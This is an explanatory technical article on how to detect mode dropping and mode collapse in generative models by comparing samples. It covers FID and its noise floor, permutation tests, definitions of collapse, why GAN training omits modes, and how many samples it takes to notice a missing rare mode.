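# Detecting mode dropping and mode collapse in generative models by comparing samples

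## Comparing a generator with its data through samples

A generative model is a statistical model that produces new examples resembling its training data, such as photographs, chest X-rays, melodies or sentences. The trained model, or generator, turns random numbers into examples. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes a design in which a computer draws a random vector z from a fixed distribution, often a standard Gaussian, and a neural network G maps it to an output x = G(z). Because z is random, the generator defines a probability distribution over its possible outputs.

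Training aims to bring that distribution close to the distribution of the data, a goal that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls distribution learning, as opposed to prediction. The two match perfectly when every region of the space of possible data has the same probability under both. For example, if one real X-ray in a hundred shows a rare fracture, one generated X-ray in a hundred should show it too. Even if every generated X-ray looks realistic, the generator can still fail to match the data by never showing the fracture (mode dropping) or by producing the same few images repeatedly (mode collapse).

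The two-cluster example is a minimal case of mode dropping. Cluster A holds 99% of the real data and cluster B holds 1%, or 0.1% in a harder version. Both clusters have unit variance in every direction, and their centres lie 10 apart. The generator produces only A, so every sample is perfectly realistic but none come from B.

With real data, nobody knows the clusters or their shares. Evaluators have a finite set of real examples, called the reference set, and as many generated samples as their compute allows. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in their *Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, ask how accurately the generated samples mimic samples from the true distribution. Inspecting samples by eye can miss dropped modes. Borji (2018), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, warns that a test of whether people mistake generated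 images for real ones may favour models that concentrate on a limited part of the data. A person who finds no B in fifty samples from the two-cluster generator has no reason to be suspicious, since fifty real examples would also contain no B about 60% of the time.

### Why likelihood does not settle the matter

An older way to judge a model of a distribution is to average the log probability density it assigns to real examples it has not seen. This is impossible for many generators. A generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns by trying to fool a second network, produces samples but no computable density. *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) describes the same obstacle for neural generators that map noise to data in a single pass. Normalizing flows and autoregressive models, among others, do allow the calculation.

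Even when a model's log-likelihood can be computed, it can be a poor guide to the quality of its samples. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes a model that draws from an excellent density p 1% of the time and from white noise the other 99%. Its density at any point x is at least 0.01·p(x), so its log-likelihood is at most log 100, or about 4.61 nats, below the excellent model's (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). On the 32-by-32-pixel images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats. A model can therefore have an excellent log-likelihood even though almost all its samples are noise. Conversely, a lookup table of training images gives convincing samples but a very poor likelihood on new data.

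Likelihood penalises a missing mode because real examples from that mode receive very low density, but averaging over all examples dilutes the penalty. If the two-cluster generator reproduces A exactly, omitting B lowers the log-likelihood by about 45 nats on each B example but only 0.44 nats on average, which is easy to overlook beside differences in the thousands.

Evaluators also cannot safely reconstruct a density from samples. One old workaround places a small Gaussian on each generated sample and scores real data under the resulting mixture. When Theis and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, samples from the true distribution scored lower (243 nats) than samples from a crude clustering model (313 nats). The conflict between likelihood and appearance persists in diffusion models, which generate samples by removing noise step by step. Developers who want attractive images often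 reweight the training objective, and *Breaking the Likelihood-Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (2025) notes that the resulting models often have lower likelihoods.

### From two sets of samples to a score

Most evaluations therefore compare the samples directly, in four steps.

1. Draw a fixed number of samples from the generator.
2. Pass each generated and each reference example through a fixed neural network, and keep the vector of features that the network computes. This vector is the embedding.
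3. Compute a distance or score from the two clouds of vectors.
4. Compare the result with a baseline, such as the score of real data against other real data.

Distances between raw data are a poor measure of similarity, which is why the comparison uses an embedding. Theis and colleagues found that shifting an image by only two pixels, a change hardly visible to the eye, could change which training image was closest to it. But if the embedding network gives two kinds of example the same features, no score computed from those features can distinguish them.

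*The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) follows the standard pipeline for images. It generates 50,000 images, embeds them with Inception-V3 (a network trained to classify photographs), and compares the embeddings with those of the ImageNet photo collection. The comparison uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which fits a Gaussian to each set of embeddings and measures the distance between the two Gaussians. A lower FID is better. FID is defined only for a set of images, so it can't score a single image.

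Papers often leave out the baseline, although a score can be nearly meaningless without it. *PanoGAN* (2025), on a generator of dental radiographs, reports FIDs of 312.8 and 364.5 for two models, each judged on 25 generated images against 2,000 real ones. But 25 real radiographs scored 138.4 against the same 2,000, so even a perfect generator would have scored near 138. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026), on a generator that adds lesions to healthy scans, uses two baselines: the FID between two batches of the same class, and the FID between healthy and truly diseased scans. Together they show how large a meaningful difference is on that dataset.

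### Bias, variance and the noise floor

Real data can score 138 against real data because the score is computed from finite samples. A metric such as FID has a population value, which would take unlimited samples to compute and is zero when the two distributions are identical. In practice, evaluators use a plug-in estimator, which replaces the true means and covariances in the population formula with sample means and covariances. The estimator's bias is the difference between its average over repeated draws and the population value. Its variance measures how far individual results scatter around that average.

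A simpler score shows how a large bias can occur with little scatter. Suppose that embeddings have 1,000 independent coordinates, each with variance 1, and that the score is the squared distance between the mean of the generated sample and the mean of the reference set, with 1,000 examples on each side. In every coordinate, each sample mean has a random error with variance 1/1,000, so the difference between the two means has an error variance of 2/1,000. Summed over 1,000 coordinates, these errors give two samples from the same distribution a score of about 2.0 on average, although the true value is 0. The standard deviation is only about 0.09, and 95% of such comparisons fall below 2.15.

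| Case | True value | Average score | Share of scores above 2.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 0 | 2.0 | 5% |
| Generator with a displaced mean | 0.5 | 2.5 | over 99% |
| Two-cluster generator, B missing | 0.01 | 2.01 | about 6% |

A metric's noise floor is the range of values it gives when comparing two independent real samples of the size used. In the example, the floor lies around 2.0, and 2.15 is a reasonable upper edge. *IPV-Bench* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) set such an edge when testing methods that alter photographs so that video generators cannot animate them convincingly. The researchers repeatedly drew two resamples of the videos made from unaltered photographs, computed a Fréchet distance between the two, and took the 95th percentile of these distances. Only 4 of 20 combinations of method and video model gave a distance above that edge. The other 16 distances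 were also nonzero, and without the floor they could have been mistaken for signs of weak protection.

This kind of noise floor covers only the variation from drawing samples. Dufour and colleagues trained the same image model 25 times with different random seeds and sampled each trained network 10 times. FID had an overall mean of 34.74, with a standard deviation of 0.14 from resampling one network and 0.44 from retraining. Drawing more samples reduces the 0.14 but not the 0.44. An evaluator can ignore the variation from retraining when testing whether one particular generator misses part of the data, but needs to account for it when testing whether a training recipe tends to cause the omission.

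### Testing a value against its floor

A two-sample test turns the comparison with the floor into a formal decision. The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) lays out the procedure. The evaluator first chooses a significance level, commonly 5%, which is the accepted risk of reporting a difference where none exists. The evaluator then computes the score and its p-value, the probability of a score at least that large if the null hypothesis is true, and rejects the hypothesis if the p-value is below the significance level. Power is the probability that the test reports a difference that does exist. The last column of the table above gives the power for the two faulty generators. It is nearly 100% for the displaced mean but barely above the significance level for the missing cluster. Power depends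 on sample size, and here the test would need nearly 30,000 examples in each sample to detect the missing cluster 90% of the time.

Most metrics have no formula for the p-value, so evaluators use a permutation test. They pool the two samples, shuffle the labels "real" and "generated" at random, and recompute the score, perhaps 999 times. If the labels carry no information, the original score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 scores. When b of m shuffles score at least as high as the original, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) argues against using b/m, which can be zero by chance. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, b/m would be zero for about 30 genes even if no gene had any effect.

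Bias matters little in this procedure because it also affects the shuffled scores. In the example, nearly all of the shuffled scores would be close to 2.0, so an observed score of 2.5 would clearly stand out.

A metric has two uses. One is to treat its raw value as the size of the discrepancy, or to rank models by it. The other is a calibrated test, which checks only whether the value exceeds what chance would give at that sample size. A heavily biased metric can work in such a test even if its raw value is too unreliable for the first use.

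Estimates of FID depend heavily on sample size, but a test based on FID can still detect dropped modes with few samples. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) compared real CIFAR-10 features with other real CIFAR-10 features and obtained an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 images a side and 1.99 with 25,000, although the true value is 0 in both cases. Yet when Chen ran FID as a permutation test, with only 200 images a side and features reduced to 128 dimensions, it detected the removal of two of the ten image classes in 93% of trials. In *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026) ran a test using the plug-in Fréchet distance on 2,048-dimensional embeddings with 390 examples a side, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix of that size well. The test still detected, in every run, a change that pulled each point toward the centre of its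 own cluster, and it raised at most 2 false alarms in 20 on unchanged data.

Kernel distances, which average a similarity function over pairs of examples, are also hard to interpret because doubling the similarity function doubles the squared distance even when the data stay the same. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) therefore compares similarity functions by the power of a permutation test based on the biased version of the statistic.

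Even a calibrated test can reject equality without showing that a mode is missing. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski ran ten comparisons involving real generators, most with 780 examples a side, and almost every test rejected equality every time. Current generators differ from their data in so many small ways that rejection is almost certain. A gap between two models' scores on one metric also doesn't establish which model is better, even when the gap is too large to attribute to chance. According to *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026), the image model Drifting-L has a lower FID than its rival iMF-XL/2 (1.24 against 1.48) but does worse on every other metric in the comparison, including one for coverage of the real data. The FID gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is many times the variation of roughly 1.3% that Dufour and colleagues measured between training runs of their own model.

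A test that does not reject is also weak evidence that the generator matches its data. When Radzikowski and Modrzejewski deleted half of the cluster whose removal moved the overall mean least, the same Fréchet test detected the change in only 1 to 4 of 20 runs.

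## What mode dropping and mode collapse mean

Let P be the distribution of the data and Q the distribution of the generator's output. For a region S of the space of possible examples, P(S) is the probability that a real example falls in S, and Q(S) is the probability that a generated one does. The generator drops S when Q(S) is far below P(S). It collapses onto a small region T when Q(T) is far above P(T), so that much of its output looks alike.

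The two failures are linked because P and Q each sum to 1. If Q has less probability than P in S, it has more than P outside S by the same amount. Dropping therefore always creates an excess somewhere, but the excess counts as collapse only when it is concentrated in a small part of the space.

In the two-cluster example, the data distribution is

P = 0.99 · N(0, I) + 0.01 · N(c, I),

where N(m, I) is a Gaussian with centre m and unit variance in every direction, and the point c lies at distance 10 from the origin. The generator's distribution is Q = N(0, I), which is cluster A alone. Let S contain every point nearer to B's centre than to A's. The border lies 5 standard deviations from each centre, so P(S) is almost exactly 0.01, while Q(S) is about 3 in 10 million. The missing 1% goes to A, whose share rises from 99% to 100%. That excess is too slight to count as collapse, and the samples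 from A are as varied as real ones. A generator can thus drop a mode without collapsing.

Other changes to the generator produce the other failures:

| Generator's output | Share in A | Share in B | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 100% | 0% | Complete dropping |
| B at a tenth of its proper rate | 99.9% | 0.1% | Partial dropping |
| A at its proper rate, the rest far from both clusters | 99% | 0% | Dropping with mode invention |
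| One fixed point in A half the time, otherwise like the data | 99.5% | 0.5% | Mode collapse |
| Both clusters, with a tenth of the real spread | 99% | 1% | Intra-mode collapse |
| 1,000 stored training examples, repeated at random | about 99% | about 1% | Memorisation |

In the last two rows the clusters have the right shares, so counting samples per cluster would reveal nothing wrong.

### PacGAN's definition

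*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) replaces "far below" with two numbers, ε and δ, where 0 ≤ ε < δ ≤ 1. P and Q show (ε, δ)-mode collapse if there is a region S where P(S) ≥ δ and Q(S) ≤ ε. This is mode dropping in the sense used here, despite its name. Mode augmentation is the reverse and requires a region where Q(S) ≥ δ and P(S) ≤ ε.

The definition applies even to data without clusters. In the paper's example, the data are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. One generator is uniform from 0.2 to 1, so it never produces the lowest fifth of the data. A second generator covers the whole interval but has 0.6 times the correct density on the lower half and 1.4 times on the upper half. The total variation distance, the largest gap between P(S) and Q(S) over all regions S, is 0.2 for both generators, but ε and δ distinguish them. With δ fixed at 0.2, ε can be 0 for the first generator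 but no lower than 0.12 for the second, which gives at least that much probability to every region that holds a fifth of the data.

Any mismatch between P and Q satisfies the definition for some ε and δ, so the definition measures how severe the collapse is, not whether it is present. How severe a case looks also depends on whether P(S) and Q(S) are compared by difference or by ratio. In the two-cluster example, P(S) exceeds Q(S) by only 0.01 but is about 35,000 times as large, so the loss of B looks minor as a difference and extreme as a ratio.

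With finite samples, an evaluator who can choose any S can make even a perfect generator appear to drop modes. For example, if S is the union of tiny balls around each reference example, it contains every reference example but almost no generated samples. Evaluators therefore need to fix the regions in advance or check them on fresh data.

### How modes disappear

A checklist of modes catches complete dropping but can easily miss partial dropping, since a single sample from B is enough to tick B off. The difference grows when many modes lose probability at once. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) tests metrics on a mixture of ten Gaussians in 64 dimensions, using a simulated generator that starts as a perfect copy of the data and ends with only one mode. In sequential dropping, the modes vanish one after another. In simultaneous dropping, nine modes lose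 probability together while the tenth gains it.

Suppose the ten modes are equally common and half of the probability has moved. Under sequential dropping, five modes are gone and the other five have 20% each. Under simultaneous dropping, all ten remain, but nine have about 4.4% each and one has 60%. The total variation distance is 0.5 in both cases, but the mode count is 5 in the first and 10 in the second.

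Whether dropping comes with collapse also depends on where the missing probability goes. *CADMA* (2026), which introduces a coverage metric of the same name, tests two cases using real CIFAR-10 images in place of generated ones. One experiment replaces images from nine of the ten classes with images from the tenth, which causes both dropping and collapse. The other treats six classes as the data and gradually replaces their images with images from the other four, until only two of the six remain. This causes dropping without collapse, because the replacements lie outside the data. The metric's collapse score rose in the first experiment and stayed low in the second.

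Mode invention means producing examples unlike any in the data. Fox, Swarup and Adiga (2025), in *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models*, illustrate this and related failures with a dataset of sports cars and pickup trucks. A generator that makes no pickups has dropped a mode, and one that makes implausible vehicles has invented one. If a generator makes both types but always in a nearly identical, average form, they call it mode shrinkage. PacGAN's mode augmentation does not distinguish invention from collapse, because it counts excess probability in a region whether or not the region contains data.

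### Too little variety inside a mode

Mode shrinkage is also called intra-mode collapse. *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a generator that produces every handwritten digit, but each in only a few writing styles.

The (ε, δ) definition does cover this failure if S cuts across the clusters. In any direction at right angles to the line between the centres, about 32% of real examples lie more than 1 unit from the centre, but practically none do for the generator in the table whose clusters have a tenth of the real spread. By this measure that generator, with δ = 0.32 and ε near 0, is far worse than the one that omits B. Intra-mode collapse is therefore dropping on a finer scale, in which the generator loses the outer part of every cluster.

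The distinction between mode dropping and mode collapse blurs when the data have no clusters. Lin, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, trained small GANs on points spread around a ring. One version covered nearly the whole ring by a lenient measure (a recall of 0.948), but its samples were bunched along the ring, and only 37% of the real points had a generated sample in their immediate neighbourhood. Adding a training term that discourages different random inputs from giving similar outputs raised that share to 84%, with recall almost unchanged. The original fault could correctly be called either collapse within a single mode or partial dropping of many short arcs.

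Memorisation is harder to classify. A generator that repeats 1,000 stored examples covers every common mode in roughly the right proportions. However, if the data are continuous and S is everything except those 1,000 points, then P(S) = 1 and Q(S) = 0, the most extreme case the (ε, δ) definition allows. This helps explain why *Stability as a Liability* (2026), a paper on language models, describes output concentrated on the training examples as "strict mode collapse". Memorisation and mode collapse still need different remedies, because a memorising generator may retain all the variety of its training set, while a severely collapsed one has lost most of it.

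Model collapse, despite the similar name, is degradation caused by training models on generated data, often over several generations. Mode dropping can be one of its symptoms (*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, 2026), but a generator can also drop modes without having been trained on generated data. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists competing definitions of model collapse, some of which require only that a model's error increase.

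### What counts as a mode

In statistics, a mode is a peak of the density. In evaluations of generators, it usually means a category that somebody has chosen. Lin, Khetan and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to divide a data space into modes, and that even rough methods usually require too much computation in high dimensions.

On the Stacked MNIST benchmark, whether a generator appears to drop modes depends on how the modes are defined. Each image combines three handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, and a classifier identifies the digits to assign the image to one of 1,000 modes, from 000 to 999. A generator that draws each digit in only one handwriting style could produce all 1,000 modes and get a perfect count, but it would miss most of the modes if they were defined by handwriting style.

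Class labels help even less with face generators, since every image belongs to the same class. Wu and colleagues instead use features from a network trained to recognise people to look for repeated identities, and find that leading GANs of the time produced some identities too often. For language models, *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) treats each distinct type of correct solution to a problem as a mode.

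Merging categories can only hide a discrepancy, because a shortage in one may cancel a surplus in another. An embedding that discards the coordinate along the line between the two cluster centres has the same effect, because A and B then coincide and the faulty generator matches the data perfectly in the embedding.

A missing tail raises a similar problem. About 0.1% of cluster A lies more than 3.1 standard deviations from its centre in any given direction, the same share that B has in the harder version of the example. A generator that omits this part of A loses as much probability as one that omits B. The (ε, δ) definition does not distinguish between these losses, although most people would say that only the generator that omits B has lost a kind of example.

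### Differences in usage

Papers use "mode dropping" and "mode collapse" inconsistently. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference in a footnote but uses the terms interchangeably. *Early Quantization Shrinks Codebook* (2026) applies "mode collapse" to any reduction in diversity and coverage. Two papers on generating graphs, *On Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models* (2022) and *Quality Measures for Dynamic Graph Generative Models* (2025), use it to mean a loss of variety within modes. The 2022 paper simulates this by replacing each graph with the centre of its cluster.

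*CADMA* notes in a footnote that the terminology varies, and its own definition of dropping is unusual. It counts only a shortage of generated samples in regions where some still appear. A mode that has disappeared entirely lowers the overall coverage score but adds nothing to the dropping score, so the dropping score can be zero even when a mode is missing.

### Why training can leave data out

Part of the explanation lies in how a training objective weighs different errors. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is an average log ratio of their densities, p for the data and q for the generator. It has two directions:

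- Forward KL, D(P‖Q), averages log(p/q) over real examples.
- Reverse KL, D(Q‖P), averages log(q/p) over generated examples.

Maximum-likelihood training minimises forward KL. For the generator that omits B, forward KL is the average loss of 0.44 nats per real example. Reverse KL depends on the densities only where the generator puts its samples. If a generator produces only A, p is 0.99 times q at practically every sample, so reverse KL is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats.

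| Data | Forward KL with B omitted | Reverse KL with B omitted |
|---|---|---|
| B is 1%, centres 10 apart | 0.44 | 0.010 |
| B is 0.1%, centres 10 apart | 0.042 | 0.0010 |
| B is 1%, centres 20 apart | 1.94 | 0.010 |
| B is 50%, centres 10 apart | 24.3 | 0.69 |

Moving B further away raises forward KL but leaves reverse KL unchanged. Even losing half the data adds only 0.69 nats to reverse KL.

The direction of the KL divergence matters most when the model is too simple to fit the data. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, gives the example of fitting a single Gaussian to a mixture of two. Minimising forward KL gives a broad Gaussian that covers both modes and generates many unrealistic samples between them. Minimising reverse KL gives a narrow Gaussian that covers either one of the modes and misses the other.

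Li and Malik (2018), in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*, conclude that maximum likelihood effectively rules out mode dropping, because the likelihood multiplies the densities of all the training examples and one very low density makes the whole product very low. The two-cluster example shows that this conclusion is too strong for a rare mode and a limited model. The single Gaussian with the lowest forward KL is centred 0.1 from A's centre and has a variance of 1.99 along the line between the clusters. Only about one sample in two million comes within 3 units of B's position on that line. Maximum likelihood has raised the density at B enough to reduce the penalty, but the generator still almost never produces B.

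GANs make it easier for the generator to omit data. The second network, the discriminator, estimates how likely each example is to be real, and the generator learns only from the discriminator's output on its own samples. The best possible discriminator gives an example the probability p/(p + q) of being real. For the generator that makes only A, this probability is 0.497 at nearly every sample, compared with 0.5 for a perfect generator. The discriminator would give examples at B a probability close to 1, but the generator puts no samples there, so it gets no signal to move towards B.

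Li and Malik connect this freedom to reverse KL. The most common GAN objective amounts to reverse KL minus a bounded quantity if the discriminator is unlimited and training has access to the true data distribution. Neither condition holds in practice. A discriminator of limited size may be unable to detect missing modes, and reverse KL is undefined between a continuous generator and a finite training set.

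*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* also gives evidence that the divergence is not the main cause. GANs trained to approximate forward KL still produce few modes, and GANs often produce fewer modes than a model of the same capacity would if it minimised reverse KL. The tutorial attributes this to the training procedure. Ideally, the generator would train against the best possible discriminator. In practice, the two networks take turns updating, so the generator can move all its output to the point the current discriminator rates most realistic. When the discriminator learns to reject that point, the generator moves to another, and it may cycle through the modes without covering them all at once.

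Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020), in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, show that collapse can also be a stable trap. Their simplest case has two real points and two generated points that can move freely, with the discriminator always at its best. The generator tries to minimise the loss, which takes four values:

| Position of the generated points | Standard GAN loss | Loss with pairing |
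|---|---|---|
| Neither is on a real point | 0 | 0 |
| One is on a real point, the other on neither | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Both are on the same real point | −0.48 | −0.35 |
| Each is on a different real point | −0.69 | −0.69 |

When both generated points sit on the same real point, one has to move away to reach the other real point. That first step raises the standard loss from −0.48 to −0.35, so the generator stays collapsed. With n real points, there are nⁿ − n! arrangements where the generator gets stuck like this, or nearly ten billion for n = 10. The alternative loss pairs each generated point with a real one and scores the difference between the discriminator's outputs for the two. Sun and colleagues prove that, with this loss, every arrangement has a path to the best one along which the loss never rises. However, their basic proofs let the points move freely, whereas real training adjusts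 the weights of a network.

An experiment by Huang and colleagues supports the theory. They trained the same small networks on Stacked MNIST with each loss, using the same two penalties to stabilise training. The standard loss produced 693 of the 1,000 modes, and the paired loss produced all 1,000. Only the loss differed, so it accounts for the missing modes. When they removed one of the two penalties, training diverged with either loss, so pairing alone was not enough to make training work.

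Lin, Khetan and colleagues instead give the discriminator several samples at once, all real or all generated, because a lack of variety is hard to detect in one sample. In their example with a uniform target, judging samples in pairs raises the total variation distance from 0.2 to 0.36 for a generator that misses part of the range, but only to 0.24 for one that covers the range unevenly. On Stacked MNIST with a small discriminator, using groups of four raised the average number of modes generated from 78.5 to 667.4.

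## How many samples it takes to notice a missing rare mode

An evaluator who compares samples can notice a missing mode only if the reference set contains examples of it. If the mode has probability p and the reference set holds n independent examples, the chance that none of them comes from the mode is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, this chance is 37%, although the expected number of examples from the mode is 1.

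The probability that n independent samples all miss a mode of probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one example, this must fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/p samples because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p = 0.0001, that is about 30,000 samples. The same calculation gives the rule of three: if a mode is absent from n samples, then with 95% confidence its probability is below 3/n. An evaluator who finds no examples of mode B among 10,000 generated samples can conclude with 95% confidence that the generator produces B less than 0.03% of the time. This shows a serious shortfall if B makes up 1% or 0.1% of the real data, but does not establish a shortfall if B makes up only 0.01%.

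Smaller evaluations are much more likely to miss a rare mode. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for language models that generate text by diffusion, gives the example of an error that occurs in one output in a thousand. A sample of 512 outputs contains no such error about 60% of the time. The sample size n must also count only independent examples, so ten scans of one patient offer roughly one chance to record a rare disease.

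### From one example to a test

One real example from a region with no generated samples is weak evidence of a missing mode, because the generator may have missed the region by chance. Suppose the evaluator knows which region to check and draws as many generated samples as there are real ones. If the two distributions give the region the same probability, each example that lands there is equally likely to be real or generated. If five examples land there, the probability that all five are real is 1/2⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. This one-sided p-value is below the usual 5% level, but with only four examples it would be 1/16, or about 6%, which is above that level.

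The number of real examples in the region varies around its mean, np. To have a 95% chance of collecting at least five, the evaluator needs np to be about 9.2, three times the value needed to see the mode once with the same probability.

The evaluator usually doesn't know where the gap is and so checks many regions. With 1,000 separate tests at the 5% level, a perfect generator could fail as many as 50 by chance. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, giving 0.00005 here. A region with 14 real examples and no generated ones has a p-value of 0.00006, slightly above this level, so the required count rises to 15.

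Drawing more generated samples is usually easy, and it helps. If the distributions agree and there are 20 generated samples for every real one, an example in the region has a 1 in 21 chance of being real, so a single real example with no generated ones gives a p-value of 4.8%. The table shows approximate reference-set sizes for a 95% chance of detection, assuming the generator never produces samples in the region.

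| Task | Real examples needed from B | B is 1% | B is 0.1% | B is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record B at least once | 1 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Test one known region, equal samples | 5 | 920 | 9,200 | 92,000 |
| Test 1,000 regions, equal samples | 15 | 2,200 | 22,000 | 220,000 |
| Test one known region, 20 generated per real | 1 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Test 1,000 regions, 20 generated per real | 4 | 780 | 7,800 | 78,000 |

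The required count grows only with the logarithm of the number of regions searched, so it reaches only 25 for a million regions. These counts hold only if the evaluator fixes the list of regions in advance.

Partial dropping is harder to detect. Suppose the generator produces B at half its proper rate, and we test one known region using equal numbers of reference and generated examples. The test then needs about 65/p reference examples, where p is B's share of the reference distribution. If p is 0.1%, that means 65,000 reference examples, seven times as many as for complete dropping.

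### What the reference set itself lacks

If the reference set contains no example of a mode, comparing it with generated samples cannot reveal whether the generator produces that mode. A realism score may even count generated samples from that mode as errors. If the generator lacks the mode too, the two sets agree and the omission goes unnoticed. This is especially likely if the training data and the reference set come from the same collection, because a gap in the collection affects both.

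An evaluator can still estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next real example belongs to a category absent from the reference set. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the Good–Turing estimate of this probability as the fraction of examples that occur exactly once. If 150 of 10,000 reference examples are each the only one in their category, the estimate is 1.5%.

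*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) explains why the Good–Turing estimate works where a plug-in estimate fails. The plug-in estimate is the share of the sample that lies in unseen categories, which is always zero. The evaluator can instead remove one example and check whether its category appears among the rest. The removed example acts as a fresh draw, and its category is new exactly when no other example shares it. The Good–Turing estimate is the fraction of the n possible removals in which the category is new.

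The estimate works well for many rare categories taken together. If 40 categories have probability 0.0001 each and all others are common, a sample of 10,000 will miss about 15 of the 40 and contain about another 15 of them exactly once. Both the missing mass and its estimate are therefore near 0.15%.

The Good–Turing estimate of missing mass can be misleading when only one mode is rare. If that mode has probability 0.0001 and the rest are common, a sample of 10,000 misses it 37% of the time. The sample then has no singletons, so the estimate is zero when the true missing mass is 0.01%. Another 37% of the time, the mode appears once, and the estimate is 0.01% when nothing is missing. Good–Turing can therefore indicate that a reference set has many gaps, but it isn't useful for detecting an isolated one.

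General guarantees are also too coarse for very rare modes. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case mean squared error of Good–Turing is between 0.608/n and 0.617/n, and no estimator can have a worst-case error below 0.25/n. With 10,000 examples, Good–Turing's worst-case root-mean-square error is about 0.8 percentage points. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme* (2014) notes that no estimator guarantees a small relative error for every distribution, even with a larger sample.

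Evaluators may want to estimate the missing mass in one region of the data, such as scans of children. Feldman and colleagues show that counting singletons within the region works if evaluators fix the region in advance, with a mean squared error of order 1/n. It can fail if they use the same sample to choose the region. In the extreme case where the region consists of exactly the categories that occur once, the estimate is as large as for the whole dataset, but the region's true missing mass is zero because the sample contains every category in it.

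A test often needs several examples of a mode, so the total mass of categories with too few examples matters as well as that of categories with none. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing approach to estimate what share of the data a deployed system will encounter has less than a chosen level of support in its dataset.

Continuous data such as embeddings rarely repeat exactly, so nearly every example would count as a singleton and the estimate would be close to 100%. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) treats a point as seen if it lies within a chosen radius of a sample. The estimate becomes the fraction of examples with no neighbour inside that radius. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) studies a related quantity for neighbourhoods on a countable set of values, the probability of landing near a value that occurred exactly k times. Overlap between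 neighbourhoods does not worsen the order of the worst-case error.

The choice of radius matters, particularly in high dimensions. If the two-cluster example has 1,000 dimensions, two points from A are typically 44.7 apart, while a point from A and a point from B are typically 45.8 apart. A radius wide enough to count most of A as seen would also count much of B as seen, even if the sample contained no points from B.

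### When the loss is spread over many categories

Testing regions one by one works when a missing region would otherwise hold enough real examples. If the missing probability is spread thinly over a huge number of categories, no single category has enough, and the evaluator must pool weak evidence from all of them. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, establish how many samples this takes. The task is to decide whether two unknown distributions over k categories are identical or at least a total variation distance e apart, and to be right at least two times in three. For every possible pair of distributions to be covered, the number of samples from each must be of order

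max(k^(2/3)/e^(4/3), k^(1/2)/e²).

Chan and colleagues also give a test that needs only this many samples, up to a constant factor. A category with X real and Y generated examples contributes ((X − Y)² − X − Y)/(X + Y) to the test statistic. A category with only one example contributes 0. A category with two examples contributes +1 if both come from the same sample and −1 if one comes from each. So all the evidence comes from categories that occur more than once, which are scarce when k is large.

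For k = 1,000,000 and e = 0.01, the first term is about 4.6 million and the second is 10 million, so the requirement is on the order of 10 million samples from each distribution, up to a constant that the theorem does not specify. A standard FID evaluation uses 50,000 images. Learning one of the distributions to the same accuracy would take on the order of k/e², or 10 billion, samples.

The construction behind the first term closely resembles a generator that drops rare modes and adds spurious ones. With k = 1,000,000 and e = 0.1, real and generated data share about 190,000 categories, which hold 90% of the probability. The other 10% of the real data is spread over 250,000 rare categories that the generator never produces, and the other 10% of the generator's output is spread over 250,000 different ones. With 200,000 samples on each side, a shared category appears only about once in each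 set. Many shared categories will appear in the real set but not the generated one, so a dropped category that appears only in the real set does not stand out.

Practically every generator differs slightly from its data, so an evaluator may prefer to test whether the difference is small or large, not whether it is zero. This test needs more samples. Chan and colleagues note that, for a fixed e, the number required grows with k as k/log k rather than k^(2/3).

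### Assumptions that reduce the requirement

The bound covers the worst case, so an evaluator who can assume more may need far fewer samples. The most useful assumption is that the loss is concentrated. If the generator omits a single category with 1% of the data, k and e are still 1,000,000 and 0.01. But the evaluator can identify the gap if the category appears 25 times in the real sample and never in the generated one, even after correcting for a million tests. A reference set of about 3,400 will usually contain at least 25 examples of the category.

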